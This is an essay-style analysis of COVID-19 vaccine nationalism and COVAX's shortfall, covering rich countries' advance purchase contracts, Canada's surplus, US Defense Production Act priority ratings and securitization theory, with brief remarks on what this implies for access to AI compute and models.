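# Vaccine nationalism, the shortfalls of COVAX and their lessons for access to AI

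## Vaccine nationalism, COVAX and emergency politics

COVAX was an international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines between rich and poor countries. The World Health Organization (WHO) led it from 2020 with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, was its main delivery partner. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024) reports that about 957 million doses arrived, against a target of 2 billion by the end of 2021. By December 2021, 70% of people in high-income countries had completed their vaccination, but only 4% had in low-income countries, where WHO had wanted 40%, as in every other country.

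Contracts reserved about a fifth of the 957 million doses for high-income countries, so the poorest received less than the total suggests. Many of the poorest still had little else to rely on. Only 21 of the 52 African Union countries with data managed to sign their own contract with a manufacturer, and Pushkaran and colleagues judge COVAX fairer for countries with few alternatives than open competition would have been. COVAX missed its own target but still did better than the likely alternative would have.

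### Scarce doses, nationalism and hoarding

Much of the blame for the shortfall fell on vaccine nationalism, a government's policy of securing vaccines for its own population first, by purchase or by restricting exports. Shao (2025), in *How Can We Prevent a Resurgence of Vaccine Nationalism?*, credits the term to Thomas Bollyky and Chad Bown, who described it as a "my country first" approach. *Vaccine nationalism and internationalism*, a study of British vaccine-trial participants, also counts both supply agreements and export bans as vaccine nationalism. When factories can fill only some of their orders, a large early contract delays later buyers much as an export ban would, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like ordinary business.

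Hoarding is a narrower idea. It means reserving or holding more of a scarce good than one can soon use while others go short. Canada had bought enough vaccine for 4.5 times its population by the end of 2021, and Pushkaran and colleagues treat any purchase beyond 100% of a population as hoarding. That threshold seems too strict for the contracts of 2020. More than 170 candidate vaccines were then in development and the head of Gavi expected most to fail, so a government that ordered five might reasonably have expected to receive one or two. By mid-2021 several vaccines had passed their trials, and keeping a place in line for all of them was harder to justify. Whether an order counts as hoarding depends on when it is judged and on whether the buyer gave up its surplus once it knew it had one.

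Early supply was short for reasons that had little to do with governments' motives. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union approved their first vaccines only in December 2020, and WHO issued its first emergency listing on 31 December. Manufacturers then had to scale up from trial batches, some of them using messenger-RNA technology, which was new to mass-market vaccines. They also competed for specialised inputs such as filters, bioreactor bags and lipids, which came from suppliers in a few countries. By February 2021, according to figures on the London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2021), world manufacturing capacity met only a fraction of the need, and 16% of the world's population had access to 60% of the supply.

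The location of vaccine production made this worse. Most COVID-19 vaccine plants were in richer countries, and African factories made about 1% of the vaccines of all kinds that Africa needed. COVAX relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute. As early as 2010, the law scholar David Fidler described global influenza vaccine capacity as "woefully inadequate" and concentrated in developed countries. According to Shao, one reason the problem persists is that governments cannot afford to keep factories running at crisis levels in years without a crisis.

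### How an issue becomes a matter of security

There were too few doses, so some countries had to wait. One explanation for why these were so consistently the poorest draws on securitization, a theory from international relations. To securitize an issue is to present it as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Buzan and Wæver were leading members of the Copenhagen School, named after the city's peace research institute.

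The theory sorts issues by how politics handles them, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out. Some issues lie outside public debate altogether. Others are ordinary political issues, which governments legislate on, fund and argue about under the usual rules. A securitized issue has moved beyond what the 1998 book calls "the established rules of the game". The size of the danger does not decide which category an issue falls into. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do, yet governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars after September 2001. On this view, calling something a security threat changes the situation as well as describing it, a little like saying "I do" at a wedding.

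*The threat of thinking in threats* documents remarks by Donald Trump in March 2020 that show the sequence. It starts when a speaker whose word carries weight, usually a minister, a head of government or another member of an elite, names a threat to the survival of something. Trump, then the American president, described the United States as "at war" and himself as a "war-time president", and he called the disease the "Chinese Virus", which gave the threat a foreign origin. In his account, the thing under threat, which the theory calls the referent object, was the American nation.

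The relevant audience, which may be the public or other politicians and officials, must then accept the claim. Until it does, the theory counts the claim only as a "securitizing move". Once the audience accepts it, the speaker can take emergency measures that the threat justifies, such as priority orders, export bans or secret contracts. On 18 March 2020 Trump signed an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government put its orders ahead of those of a manufacturer's other customers. Congress did not overturn the order. It covered protective equipment and ventilators, since no vaccine existed yet, but officials later used the same law for vaccine production.

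Acceptance is the hardest step to observe. Americans may have put up with the order because of the war talk, or because hospitals were short of masks. Stritzel (2007) criticised the scheme of speech act, speaker and audience for internal tensions and vagueness. This matters in cases like this one because researchers who cannot distinguish an audience that was persuaded from one that would have agreed anyway will find securitization almost everywhere.

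The choice of referent object, the thing to be protected, matters at least as much as the alarm. At about the same time, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was calling the virus a "common enemy" and an "enemy of humanity". He too used the vocabulary of war, but he wanted to protect everyone, and the remedy that followed was cooperation. COVAX officials similarly insisted that nobody was safe until everybody was safe. Both sides of the argument over sharing vaccines therefore used emergency language. If such language did harm, it was probably when people who controlled factories and budgets spoke of protecting the nation.

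*The Politics of Exceptionalism* (Kirk and McDonald, 2021) examines how the prime ministers of Britain, Australia and New Zealand justified national lockdowns and border closures between 16 and 30 March 2020. The measures were similar, but the justifications varied a good deal. The New Zealand case suggested to Kirk and McDonald that a government could take extraordinary steps without the language of security. They also found that British practice fitted securitization theory badly, because they doubted that leaders there were using talk of threat to win consent they would otherwise have lacked. *The Publicness of Pandemic Security and the Shortcomings of Governmentality* adds that Trump and Boris Johnson were both reluctant at first to treat the pandemic as a security matter.

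These findings concern lockdowns and borders. A lockdown needs the cooperation of the whole population, but a vaccine purchase needs only a few officials and a budget, so if anything it depends less on security rhetoric. Kharkevich and Zinovieva, in *Vaccine Nationalism as a Great Power Competition*, argue that national alarm about COVID-19 was part of a larger story about rivalry between great powers, and that this story made vaccine nationalism seem legitimate and cooperation on production seem unwise. That would help explain why governments competed over a virus that threatened all of them, but it is hard to test against the simpler explanation that governments look after their own voters.

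### The swine flu precedent

Governments had faced a similar choice eleven years earlier. A new strain of H1N1 influenza, known as swine flu, appeared in Mexico and California in April 2009. WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June, and the first vaccines became available in the United States in October, according to *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries*. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation proposed that developing countries get vaccine in the same timeframe as developed ones.

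By then most of the vaccine had been sold. *COVID vaccine nationalism* (Bailey, 2021) reports that the United States ordered more than 600 million doses before the June declaration, between 30% and 60% of what the world seemed likely to produce. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) describes how developed countries together bought virtually everything that companies could make. They also distrusted one another. Australia told the manufacturer CSL to meet domestic needs before exporting to the United States, and Canada gave its contract to a Canadian company for fear that foreign governments would block shipments.

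Donations came slowly. On 17 September 2009 the United States pledged 10% of its purchases to WHO. On 28 October, with production behind schedule, Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius said that the donation would wait until all at-risk Americans had access. Fidler points out that developed countries offered doses only after learning that one dose was enough for an adult, which doubled the supply, and that the virus was mild. According to WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010), it had pledges of about 200 million doses by 2 August 2010. WHO declared the pandemic over that month. Between January and November 2010 it shipped 78 million doses to 77 countries.

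In Fidler's explanation, which makes little reference to panic, WHO and the developing countries had no leverage beyond appeals to fairness. International law gave them none, because a state controls the vaccine made on its territory and the vaccine it imports. Talks on a binding exchange of virus samples for vaccines had already broken down over benefits, and at least one news report said that developed countries wanted to protect their ability to place advance orders. Fidler looked for other resources that states had agreed to share fairly and found few, if any. States revised the best-known attempt, which covered deep-seabed minerals, after the United States and other rich countries objected. His prediction, which COVID-19 bore out, was that a more severe strain would "reinforce rather than overcome" the pattern, because rich states would value their freedom of action more when more was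 at stake.

COVAX's founders knew this history. For *Risky business*, Stein (2021) interviewed ten people in and around the scheme, and quotes one who had worked on its financing in early 2020. This person said world leaders had recognised that they could not repeat the bilateral deals of 2009, which the interviewee called "a moral catastrophe". One anonymous recollection is weak evidence, but a COVAX background paper of March 2020 also warned that it was critical to avoid high-income governments signing purchase contracts directly with manufacturers and so monopolising the vaccine. COVAX nevertheless allowed its members to sign such contracts.

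### The two claims

The vaccine experience is a warning about artificial intelligence only if two claims hold. The first is that emergency politics caused the shortfall, because governments that had come to see vaccines as a matter of national survival reserved doses and blocked exports, and that under ordinary politics COVAX would have come much closer to its target of 2 billion doses.

Shao gives the clearest argument that vaccine nationalism depends on treating health as a question of national security. He says it also requires vaccines to be scarce and the disease to have become a pandemic. Without the security condition, he argues, doctors would allocate doses by medical need. Vaccine nationalism declined after 2021 as production soared, which supports his point about scarcity but is much weaker evidence for his point about security. The security point also fits poorly with his view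 that states live in a "self-help" world in which all of them will try to vaccinate their own people as soon as possible. If that is true, it is unclear why they would need to see health as a security question first.

The 2009 episode raises the same doubt. On 7 May 2009, five weeks before WHO declared a pandemic, the Washington Post reported that rich nations already had contracts for the vaccine. They had reserved their supply in quieter times, as part of routine planning. Scholars have studied both H1N1 and the earlier avian flu in terms of security, so one could argue that pandemic planning was itself a product of security thinking. But if routine contracts count as emergency logic, the claim loses much of its content.

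Emergency politics also led governments to spend enormous sums on vaccines, and scientists produced one in under a year. Under ordinary politics, vaccines might have been shared more fairly but arrived much later. The shortfalls also had other causes. In Nigeria, 58% of immunization centres lacked electricity, and Burundi's government stayed out of COVAX for a long time because it distrusted the vaccines. Weak delivery systems help explain the 4% coverage figure, but they explain less of the missing billion doses, because COVAX never received most of them.

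Fidler's prediction rests on the severity of the disease, while securitization theory rests on how leaders presented it. The two are hard to separate for COVID-19 because the disease was dangerous and leaders also described it in the language of war, so both predict the same behavior. One test is whether governments signed their vaccine contracts before they started talking about war, in which case the talk cannot have caused the contracts. Another is whether countries that avoided such talk bought fewer doses per person.

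The other claim is that governments would follow the same pattern if they securitized AI. They would reserve compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems), restrict the export of chips and models, and leave other countries waiting for safety tools and economic benefits. Chips resemble doses in that a chip installed in one country's data centre is unavailable to everyone else. But anyone who has a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, so a shortage of models has to come from secrecy, law or a lack of chips to run them on.

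A further, and perhaps larger, difference is that a donated vaccine dose cannot be used against the donor. A rich country that kept its surplus in 2021 could not plausibly claim that sharing was dangerous in itself. A government can make that claim about powerful chips or AI models, and it will sometimes be right. A restriction on AI can therefore look just like hoarding from outside but have a security reason that the vaccine restrictions lacked.

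## Advance purchases by rich states in 2020 and 2021

COVAX allowed its members to make their own deals with manufacturers, and by the end of August 2020 Canada, Britain and the European Union had done so. They used advance purchase agreements, which are contracts to buy a product before it has been approved or made. The buyer often pays part of the price upfront and may lose that money if the product fails. The manufacturer gets cash to start production while its trials are still running, and the buyer gets a claim on a stated number of doses. The buyer must take the firm doses if the regulator approves the vaccine, and may order optional doses later.

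Taylor (2021) reports in *What have we learned in one year of COVAX?* that by 23 April 2021 high-income countries had confirmed purchases of 4.7 billion doses, more than half of the 8.9 billion purchased worldwide. COVAX had 1.12 billion on order and had delivered 43 million.

### What the four buyers signed

Britain launched a Vaccine Taskforce on 17 April 2020, when around 190 vaccines were in development. Officials shortlisted 23, began detailed checks on 12 and opened negotiations with six companies. In June the business department put the chance of getting a successful vaccine into use on schedule at between 26% and 77%. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the government had signed five contracts by 8 December: 100 million doses from AstraZeneca in August, 60 million from Valneva in September, 40 million from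 Pfizer and 60 million from Novavax in October, and 7 million from Moderna in November. The contracts covered about four doses per head and were expected to cost £2.9 billion.

Nearly a third of the money, £914 million, was payable up front. Only one contract provided for a full refund if the vaccine failed to win approval. Two others provided for a partial refund, and the last two for none. The government also agreed to cover the companies' legal liability for side effects, in four cases without a cap. By the end of October 2021 it had spent £5.6 billion on the programme, including the cost of giving the vaccines in England, according to the National Audit Office's *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022).

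Four of the five contracts also gave Britain priority in delivery. The European Court of Auditors found in *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022) that one of these clauses covered only the initial order. Another covered only doses made in Britain, so doses that the company brought in from abroad to make up a shortfall would have had no priority. None of the contracts penalised late delivery.

The European Union started later, partly because its emergency rules did not let the Commission buy vaccines for member states until April 2020. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands formed a buying alliance, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. The Commission took over the talks on behalf of all 27 members when it launched its own procurement on 18 June.

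The EU signed six contracts in 2020, for about 1 billion firm doses and 960 million optional ones. The firm doses came to a little over two per person, or roughly one full course for everyone if all the vaccines worked. By November 2021 the total had reached 4.6 billion, or ten per person. Critics of the EU can easily misuse that figure, because about 1.8 billion of those doses came from a single Pfizer contract signed in May 2021. Half of the doses in that contract were optional, and the firm half was for delivery in 2022 and 2023, so they took little or nothing from the scarce supply of early 2021.

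None of the EU's eight advance agreements explicitly gave it priority if world demand exceeded supply. The companies only warranted that they had no conflicting contracts and, in AstraZeneca's case, promised their "best reasonable efforts". In the first quarter of 2021 AstraZeneca delivered 30 million doses to the EU instead of 120 million. The Commission sued, and in June a Brussels court ruled that the company had intentionally breached the contract by reserving two of its sites, one Dutch and one British, to supply Britain. So even a firm order for 300 million doses did not stop the company from supplying another buyer first. Two of the contracts that the Commission signed in 2021 did give the EU priority, with penalties, from 2022 onward.

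The United States began funding research on vaccine candidates in March 2020 and announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and buy vaccines, on 15 May. By 30 September 2021, according to the European auditors, it had committed at least $28.2 billion to buy 1.7 billion doses from six manufacturers. That total includes orders placed before and after the trials. The United States gained priority by using the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on all six companies' orders for raw materials. Under five of the six agreements, government officials also worked inside the factories, so the government learned of production problems early.

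Canada had very little capacity to make vaccines at home and bought more widely. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022) dates Canada's seven agreements: Moderna on 24 July 2020, Sanofi in September, Pfizer in October, Medicago, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson in November, and Novavax on 19 January 2021. Together they covered up to 414 million doses for 38.7 million people. The auditors could read the contracts, but confidentiality clauses limited what they could publish, so the public does not know the split between firm and optional doses or any priority terms.

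| Buyer | Contracts up to | Doses | Doses per head (rounded) | Paid in advance | Priority in delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2021 | 1.7 billion | 5 | No separate figure; at least $28.2 billion committed in all | Through priority-rated orders for supplies |
| Britain | December 2020 | 267 million | 4 | £914 million | In four of five contracts |
| European Union | November 2021 | 2.4 billion firm, 2.2 billion optional | 5 firm, 10 with options | €2.55 billion | In none of the eight advance agreements |
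| Canada | January 2021 | Up to 414 million | 11 with options | Confidential | Confidential |

The rows cover different periods, and only some include options, so the per-head figures are a poor basis for ranking the buyers. They do show that all four ordered enough for at least two courses per resident, though the EU reached that level only after 2020.

### Canada's surplus

The 414 million doses were a maximum, and Canada had paid for about 169 million by the end of May 2022, at an estimated 30 Canadian dollars each, or about 5 billion in total. Canadians had received 84.1 million of them. Another 32.5 million were in federal and provincial inventories, a few million of them with unknown status, and most were due to expire by the end of the year. The Public Health Agency declared 50.6 million surplus, about 30 percent of the doses paid for. It had donated 15.3 million of these and was offering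 21.7 million to other countries. The other 13.6 million had expired before any country took them.

The agency had identified this risk in the summer of 2020 and expected to donate whatever it did not need. Six of the seven vaccines won approval, and each approval obliged Canada to buy a fixed quantity. Auditor General Karen Hogan criticized the waste but told reporters that signing several agreements was "a prudent approach given all the uncertainty back in 2020" (CP24, *Most unused COVID-19 vaccines will expire at the end of the year*).

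That defence is strong for the firm doses but weaker for the optional ones, which Canada kept ordering from Pfizer and Moderna after it knew that both vaccines worked. Officials cited waning immunity, shorter intervals between boosters and the wish to speed up deliveries, among other reasons. But by 27 July 2021 Canada had received more than 66 million doses, enough to give two to everyone then eligible, and it paid for roughly another 100 million over the next ten months. The charge of hoarding is much stronger for those later doses than for the contracts of 2020.

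In February 2021, Canada also bought 2 million doses made by the Serum Institute, to get vaccine quickly. The quantity was small, but the doses came from the manufacturer COVAX relied on most.

### A queue at one factory

To illustrate how much advance purchases could delay COVAX, suppose that one manufacturer makes 100 million doses a month. Rich buyers book 800 million doses, and COVAX later books 200 million.

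If the manufacturer serves its customers in order, the rich buyers receive their doses in months 1 to 8, on average in month 4.5, and COVAX receives its doses in months 9 and 10, on average in month 9.5. If the manufacturer instead splits each month's output in proportion to the orders, both groups receive their doses on average in month 5.5, which is one month later for the rich buyers and four months earlier for COVAX.

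If the rich buyers' early money paid for a second production line that doubled output, the manufacturer would finish their order in month 4 and COVAX's in month 5. COVAX would still be last in the queue, but on average it would get its doses slightly sooner than under equal sharing without the extra line. On these numbers, early money leaves COVAX no worse off than equal sharing if it raises output by at least 80%. In general, the percentage increase in output must at least match the percentage of all orders that are ahead of COVAX's. If rich buyers hold half the order book, a 50% increase is enough.

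This example is still slightly too favorable to the rich buyers. The same money could have paid for the same second line and bought doses for a common pool. Everyone would then have received vaccine in month 3 on average, so national priority gets the rich buyers their doses half a month earlier and delays COVAX's by two months. The example supports national priority only if governments would not have paid early without it.

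Surplus orders also affect how long COVAX waits. If the rich buyers in the first version needed only 400 million of their 800 million doses and gave up their other places in the queue in time, COVAX would get its doses in months 5 and 6. That is as early on average as under equal sharing, and it requires no new factory. If the buyers keep the surplus until the doses have been made and delivered, as Canada did with part of its own, COVAX benefits much less.

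### Did the early money add capacity?

Advance purchases added some production capacity. The European Court of Auditors concluded that capacity grew to a significant extent because manufacturers made commercial decisions in response to contracts with the Commission and other customers. Many made these decisions before the Commission set up a task force on production in February 2021. British payments helped fund the start of manufacturing as well as clinical trials, and Canada's advance payments also supported production before approval. A company with no approved vaccine had little reason to build a large production line at its own expense.

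But the auditors did not estimate how much output the contracts added, and there are reasons to doubt that the contracts came close to doubling it in the months that mattered most to COVAX. According to the Commission, the worst shortages in the first half of 2021 were of specialised inputs such as filters, and giving vaccine makers more money does not quickly increase the supply of filters. When several manufacturers compete for the same stock, part of any one firm's gain comes at the expense of the others. EU officials met regularly with their American counterparts about shortages linked to US priority orders. In February 2021 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, admitted that "we have underestimated the difficulties inherent in mass production". By the end of June, AstraZeneca and Janssen, the Johnson & Johnson company that made its vaccine, had each delivered only a third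 of what they owed the EU.

By December 2020 the British government had committed £302 million to vaccine manufacturing. Of this, £127 million went to a centre due to start production in June 2021, and £93 million to another due to open at the end of that year. The total also included £42 million for putting vaccine into vials, which was useful sooner, from August 2020. Most of this capacity could add little to supply in the first half of 2021, when doses were scarcest.

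The advance purchases probably brought forward much of the supply that appeared in late 2021, but added much less to supply that spring. If so, queue-jumping hurt COVAX most in the early months, and the harm faded as new production lines opened. This is a guess from scattered evidence, and a proper estimate would need the manufacturers' production records.

It is unclear whether governments would have paid early into a common pool. COVAX began with no money, and many members were slow to turn their pledges into payments, according to Time magazine. Britain paid £71 million for its own access to the vaccines that COVAX was ordering for its members and offered up to £548 million in aid for poorer countries, compared with £2.9 billion for its own contracts. It seems to have been willing to fund a pool in addition to its own contracts, but not instead of them. Taylor accepts this and suggests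 that manufacturers might commit 20% of every batch to COVAX and let wealthy countries take the other 80%, so that no leader has to explain to voters why doses are being given up. In the illustrative example, COVAX's order is a fifth of the total, so her rule would produce the same result as equal sharing.

### The ethics of putting one's own citizens first

Some writers hold that governments owe their citizens priority. In June 2020 Peter Marks, a senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared vaccines to the oxygen masks in an aeroplane, where you put on your own before helping others. Shao argues more carefully that the legitimacy of a representative government depends partly on whether it protects its citizens' interests, including their health. A country that reaches herd immunity sooner can also reopen its schools and factories sooner. He concludes that vaccine nationalism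 breaks no moral rule when judged by political ethics. Taylor, who wants much more sharing, agrees that leaders who put their own people first when they can are doing "their job".

Bollyky and Bown (2020), in *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism*, answer that oxygen masks "do not drop only in first class". Unlike a passenger who puts on a mask, a government that takes the first 800 million doses leaves fewer for others. Shao also relies heavily on the claim that every state would behave in the same way in an anarchic world. That may well be true as a prediction, but it does not show that such behavior is permissible. He suspects that the leaders of poorer countries who signed an open letter against vaccine nationalism in May 2020 were themselves trying to get doses earlier. Perhaps they were, but that would not weaken their argument for sharing.

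Others accept national priority up to a limit. The bioethicists Kyle Ferguson and Arthur Caplan argue that justice includes a limited partiality towards fellow citizens. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021) that a government may keep doses for its residents until deaths fall to about the level of a bad influenza season, which societies tolerate without emergency measures, and must then share. Bollyky and Bown propose something similar for practical reasons. They thought politicians might agree to share after protecting health workers, nursing homes and other vulnerable groups, if they knew from research how many doses this would take.

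The usual objection is that the limit can shift. New variants and fading immunity can push deaths back up, and a government that decides for itself when it has done enough will tend to find reasons for another round, as Canadian officials did with boosters. Governments also want open schools and a working economy, and a flu-season standard makes them share doses before they have fully secured either. I find the first objection more serious, because an outside body could set the threshold, but few governments would accept its ruling in the middle of a pandemic. Still, it is hard to think of even a loose limit that would have allowed Canada to let 13.6 million surplus doses expire.

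On the strictest view, national priority has no justification. Shao sets out the case from medical ethics, which is that doctors should give vaccine first to those at highest risk, such as health workers and the old, wherever they live. In *COVID-19 vaccine apartheid and the failure of global cooperation*, Brown and Rosier (2023) use the term "vaccine apartheid", as the head of WHO had done, to stress that they regard the actual distribution as a moral failure.

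In the queue example, moving from strict order to equal sharing delays 800 million doses by one month and brings 200 million forward by four months, so the total waiting time does not change. Sharing is better only because of who receives the doses. COVAX's first doses would go to nurses and elderly people in countries with almost no vaccine, while the rich buyers' last doses would go to healthy adults or into storage. The case for sharing is much weaker if it means taking doses from an elderly person in Toronto in January 2021.

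The main defence of these purchases is that rich countries' taxpayers funded much of the research and bore the risk of failure, and would have paid less without a special claim to the vaccines. This is plausible as a claim about incentives, and it justifies some priority for those who paid. But it does not show how much priority, or justify any for doses ordered after the risk had passed.

### Why governments bought so much

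Many emergency measures fit the securitization account. Canada used emergency contracting powers to buy vaccines without competitive bidding. The EU amended its emergency rules and paid its advances from a disaster fund. Britain simplified its approval procedures and appointed a taskforce chair who reported directly to the prime minister. The American government used defence officials and defence law in its vaccine effort. Some of the language also fits. Peter Navarro, who led Trump's effort on medical supply chains, said that the United States "cannot necessarily depend on other countries, even close allies", for goods from face masks to vaccines.

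Secrecy fits the theory less well than it seems to. The National Audit Office withheld the price of each British contract for a commercial reason, since disclosure would have weakened the government's position in its remaining negotiations. The Commission's conduct is harder to excuse. Von der Leyen personally conducted the preliminary talks for the Pfizer contract of May 2021, and the Commission gave its auditors no information about these talks when they asked.

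Trump was calling himself a war-time president in March 2020, before the Canadian, British and European contracts began in July and August, so the talk of war could have influenced them. The sizes of the orders fit that theory less well. Canada reserved eleven doses per resident, more than the United States, Britain or the European Union. Yet its prime minister, Justin Trudeau, was one of nine leaders who called for distribution by need in July 2020, the month Canada signed with Moderna. The comparison is rough, because Canada had few vaccine factories of its own and so had more reason than the United States to worry about delivery.

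Brown and Rosier explain the same conduct without appealing to securitization. They blame governments' accountability to voters at home, short time horizons, weak commitment to non-binding agreements, and unwillingness to curb the influence of drug companies. Before any Western regulator approved a vaccine, Bollyky and Bown had already argued that few voters would accept that a relative must wait so that the virus spreads more slowly abroad, and that leaders facing an election would hear from those voters first.

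Bollyky and Bown liken vaccine allocation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although all would do better if they all cooperated. A government that expects others to reserve doses must do the same or get its doses last, and one that expects them to share can still gain by reserving. Bollyky and Bown hoped that an enforceable agreement could change these incentives, because vaccine makers depended on inputs from one another's countries. One ingredient in several candidates came from a Chilean tree and was processed in Sweden, so either country could have withheld it from a government that broke the agreement. Governments signed no such agreement before the first deliveries.

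Industry influence is the least well documented of these explanations. Brown and Rosier acknowledge that most contact between governments and drug companies happens in private and that researchers must usually infer it. Much of their evidence concerns patents, where several rich countries with large drug industries opposed a waiver. Canada did not support the waiver either, though none of its large companies produced a COVID-19 vaccine, so a wish to protect home industry cannot fully explain these positions. Prices are better evidence of why rich countries got doses first. *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health* (Chattu, Pushkaran and Narayanan, 2024) reports WHO data showing that high-income countries paid $20.67 for a Pfizer dose and $25.50 for a Moderna dose, while low-income countries paid $7 and $10. A company with too few doses for all its customers had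 a good commercial reason to serve high-income countries first, regardless of political rhetoric about war.

Governments' ordinary accountability to their own citizens explains why they wanted to be first and why they kept buying into 2021 and 2022, when the emergency was easing. Emergency powers explain how they could buy so quickly, and the US government also used them to decide which manufacturers got scarce supplies. There is little evidence that war language itself caused the purchases, and the early contracts of 2009 had already given reason to doubt that it did.

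### How much blame the purchases deserve

COVAX largely blamed rich countries for its shortfall. Chattu and colleagues call it "a highly stretched argument" to treat advance purchase agreements as the primary cause. They argue that the type of contract cannot be the cause, since COVAX used advance commitments too. They blame the secrecy of manufacturers' order books more, and accuse the companies of deliberately delaying deliveries to COVAX. They also list weaknesses in COVAX's design, including its tolerance of side deals and its lack of early funding.

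They mainly reject the idea that drug companies' contracts did the damage alone, and they are right, since a single cause was never likely. Yet they also say that manufacturers preferred to deliver to high-income countries and pushed COVAX to the back of the queue, as critics of the purchases complain. Elsewhere in the commentary, they hold governments, as buyers, equally responsible for the gap.

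Gian Gandhi, who coordinated COVAX supply at UNICEF, told Time that the delay at the Serum Institute was one of the largest reasons COVAX fell behind. India's halt to exports left COVAX about 190 million doses short by the end of June 2021. Rich states did not impose the halt, but their spending may help explain why COVAX depended so heavily on one company. Gandhi said the Gates Foundation had backed a deal with the Serum Institute in the summer of 2020, and he was not sure there had been another way, "because there wasn't any other money". Governments with money were spending most of it on their own contracts that summer. With more early funding, COVAX might have secured a second large supplier, and India's decision would then have done it less harm.

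## Export restrictions in the United States, the European Union and India

A government with vaccine factories on its territory could restrict exports as well as rely on its place in a manufacturer's queue. The United States, the European Union and India all restricted exports in 2021, under different laws. The number of doses COVAX lost as a result ranged from almost none in one case to perhaps several hundred million in another.

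### Priority orders in the United States

The United States had no formal ban on vaccine exports. It kept doses in the country through its contracts with manufacturers, most of them backed by the Defense Production Act. Section 101(a) of the act lets the president require companies to accept an order and fill it before others, according to a report to Congress by FEMA, the federal emergency agency.

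US officials give a contract priority under the Defense Production Act by attaching one of two ratings to it (Bown, 2022, *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*). The higher rating, DX, needs cabinet-level approval and in 2018 covered only 13 military programmes, including the B-2 bomber and Air Force One. The vaccine contracts carried the lower rating, DO, which still puts an order ahead of all ordinary commercial orders.

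Suppose a company makes 100 bioreactor bags a month (sterile plastic liners for the tanks in which vaccine ingredients grow) and has 200 on order from ordinary customers, a two-month wait. Vaccine makers with rated contracts then start ordering 60 bags a month. The supplier must fill those orders first, even though they arrived last. That leaves 40 bags a month for the ordinary customers, who now wait five months. The supplier may not charge more for the rated orders, and the act shields it from liability to the customers whose orders it delays. The penalties for refusing to comply include fines and prison.

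A company with a rated contract must also put the rating on its own orders for inputs, and its suppliers must do the same, so the priority reaches firms that have never dealt with the government. In December 2020 Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of its drug for thyroid eye disease, because a rated vaccine order had forced the contractor Catalent to break its agreement to bottle the drug. Rated orders took precedence over unrated ones from American and foreign customers alike, so an American patient could lose out as easily as an Indian factory. But only orders that served a US government contract could carry a rating, so in practice foreign vaccine plants queued behind American ones.

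According to *The WTO and Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience during a Pandemic* (Bown, 2023), the contracts also required companies to deliver the government's first 100 million or more finished doses before supplying anyone else, and their American plants could not export those doses. In its July 2020 contract with Pfizer, the government also promised not to resell any of the doses, which made it harder to pass on a surplus later.

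Pfizer refused a priority rating in its first contract with the US government. It then had trouble getting inputs, perhaps because its competitors' orders came first, and asked the government for help. Its second contract, signed on 22 December 2020, carried a DO priority rating. Once some vaccine makers had priority, those without it were at a disadvantage.

According to *The Real Vaccine Procurement Problem* (Bollyky and Bown, 2021), Trump had used the Defense Production Act relatively sparingly for vaccines, and Biden campaigned on using it more. On 5 February 2021, the new administration announced that it was extending Pfizer's priority to orders for filling pumps and filtration units. The announcement met a domestic demand for action, but it also gave foreign governments a reason to blame the United States for shortages.

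Of the three instruments, the American one fits securitization theory best. It relied on defence law, and the order of events also fits, since Trump declared a national emergency in March 2020, about six months before Moderna's contract received its rating. But although the procedure was extraordinary for vaccine makers, defence officials had long used it to buy weapons. The Defense Department places about 300,000 rated orders a year.

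In December 2020 Gregory Gillette, the senior counsel of Operation Warp Speed, said officials had an obligation to ensure that companies used the Defense Production Act only "to benefit US Government orders". Bown doubts that the law prevented the government from supplying other countries. The government could have ordered doses for them itself, as it did in July 2021, when it bought 500 million Pfizer doses for COVAX.

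By the end of April 2021 manufacturers had supplied more than 250 million doses to the American public. *As EU Tells US to Export Covid Vaccine Doses Before Suspending Patents* (Common Dreams, 2021) reports that in May the French president, Emmanuel Macron, complained that "100% of the vaccines produced in the United States are for the American market". Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, also wanted the export barriers removed, and told Jerving (2021) of the development news site Devex that this was the key to expanding the vaccine's supply worldwide.

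The export terms may also have done some good. Because American plants could not send their first doses abroad, companies built separate supply chains in Europe and elsewhere, which protected the rest of the world if one country closed its borders or one plant failed. Bown notes that the same investment at American plants might have produced more doses sooner, because workers there would have learned faster. By the end of 2021, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses and Indian plants 1.6 billion, compared with 1 billion in the United States, more than half of which had gone abroad. American restrictions did most of their harm in the first few months of 2021, when US plants were still ahead of plants everywhere else except China.

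### How a shortage of inputs spread

A vaccine plant needs all its inputs at the same time. If the bags are late, a batch cannot start, and the filters and growth media sit unused. A delay at one supplier can therefore hold up factories in several countries.

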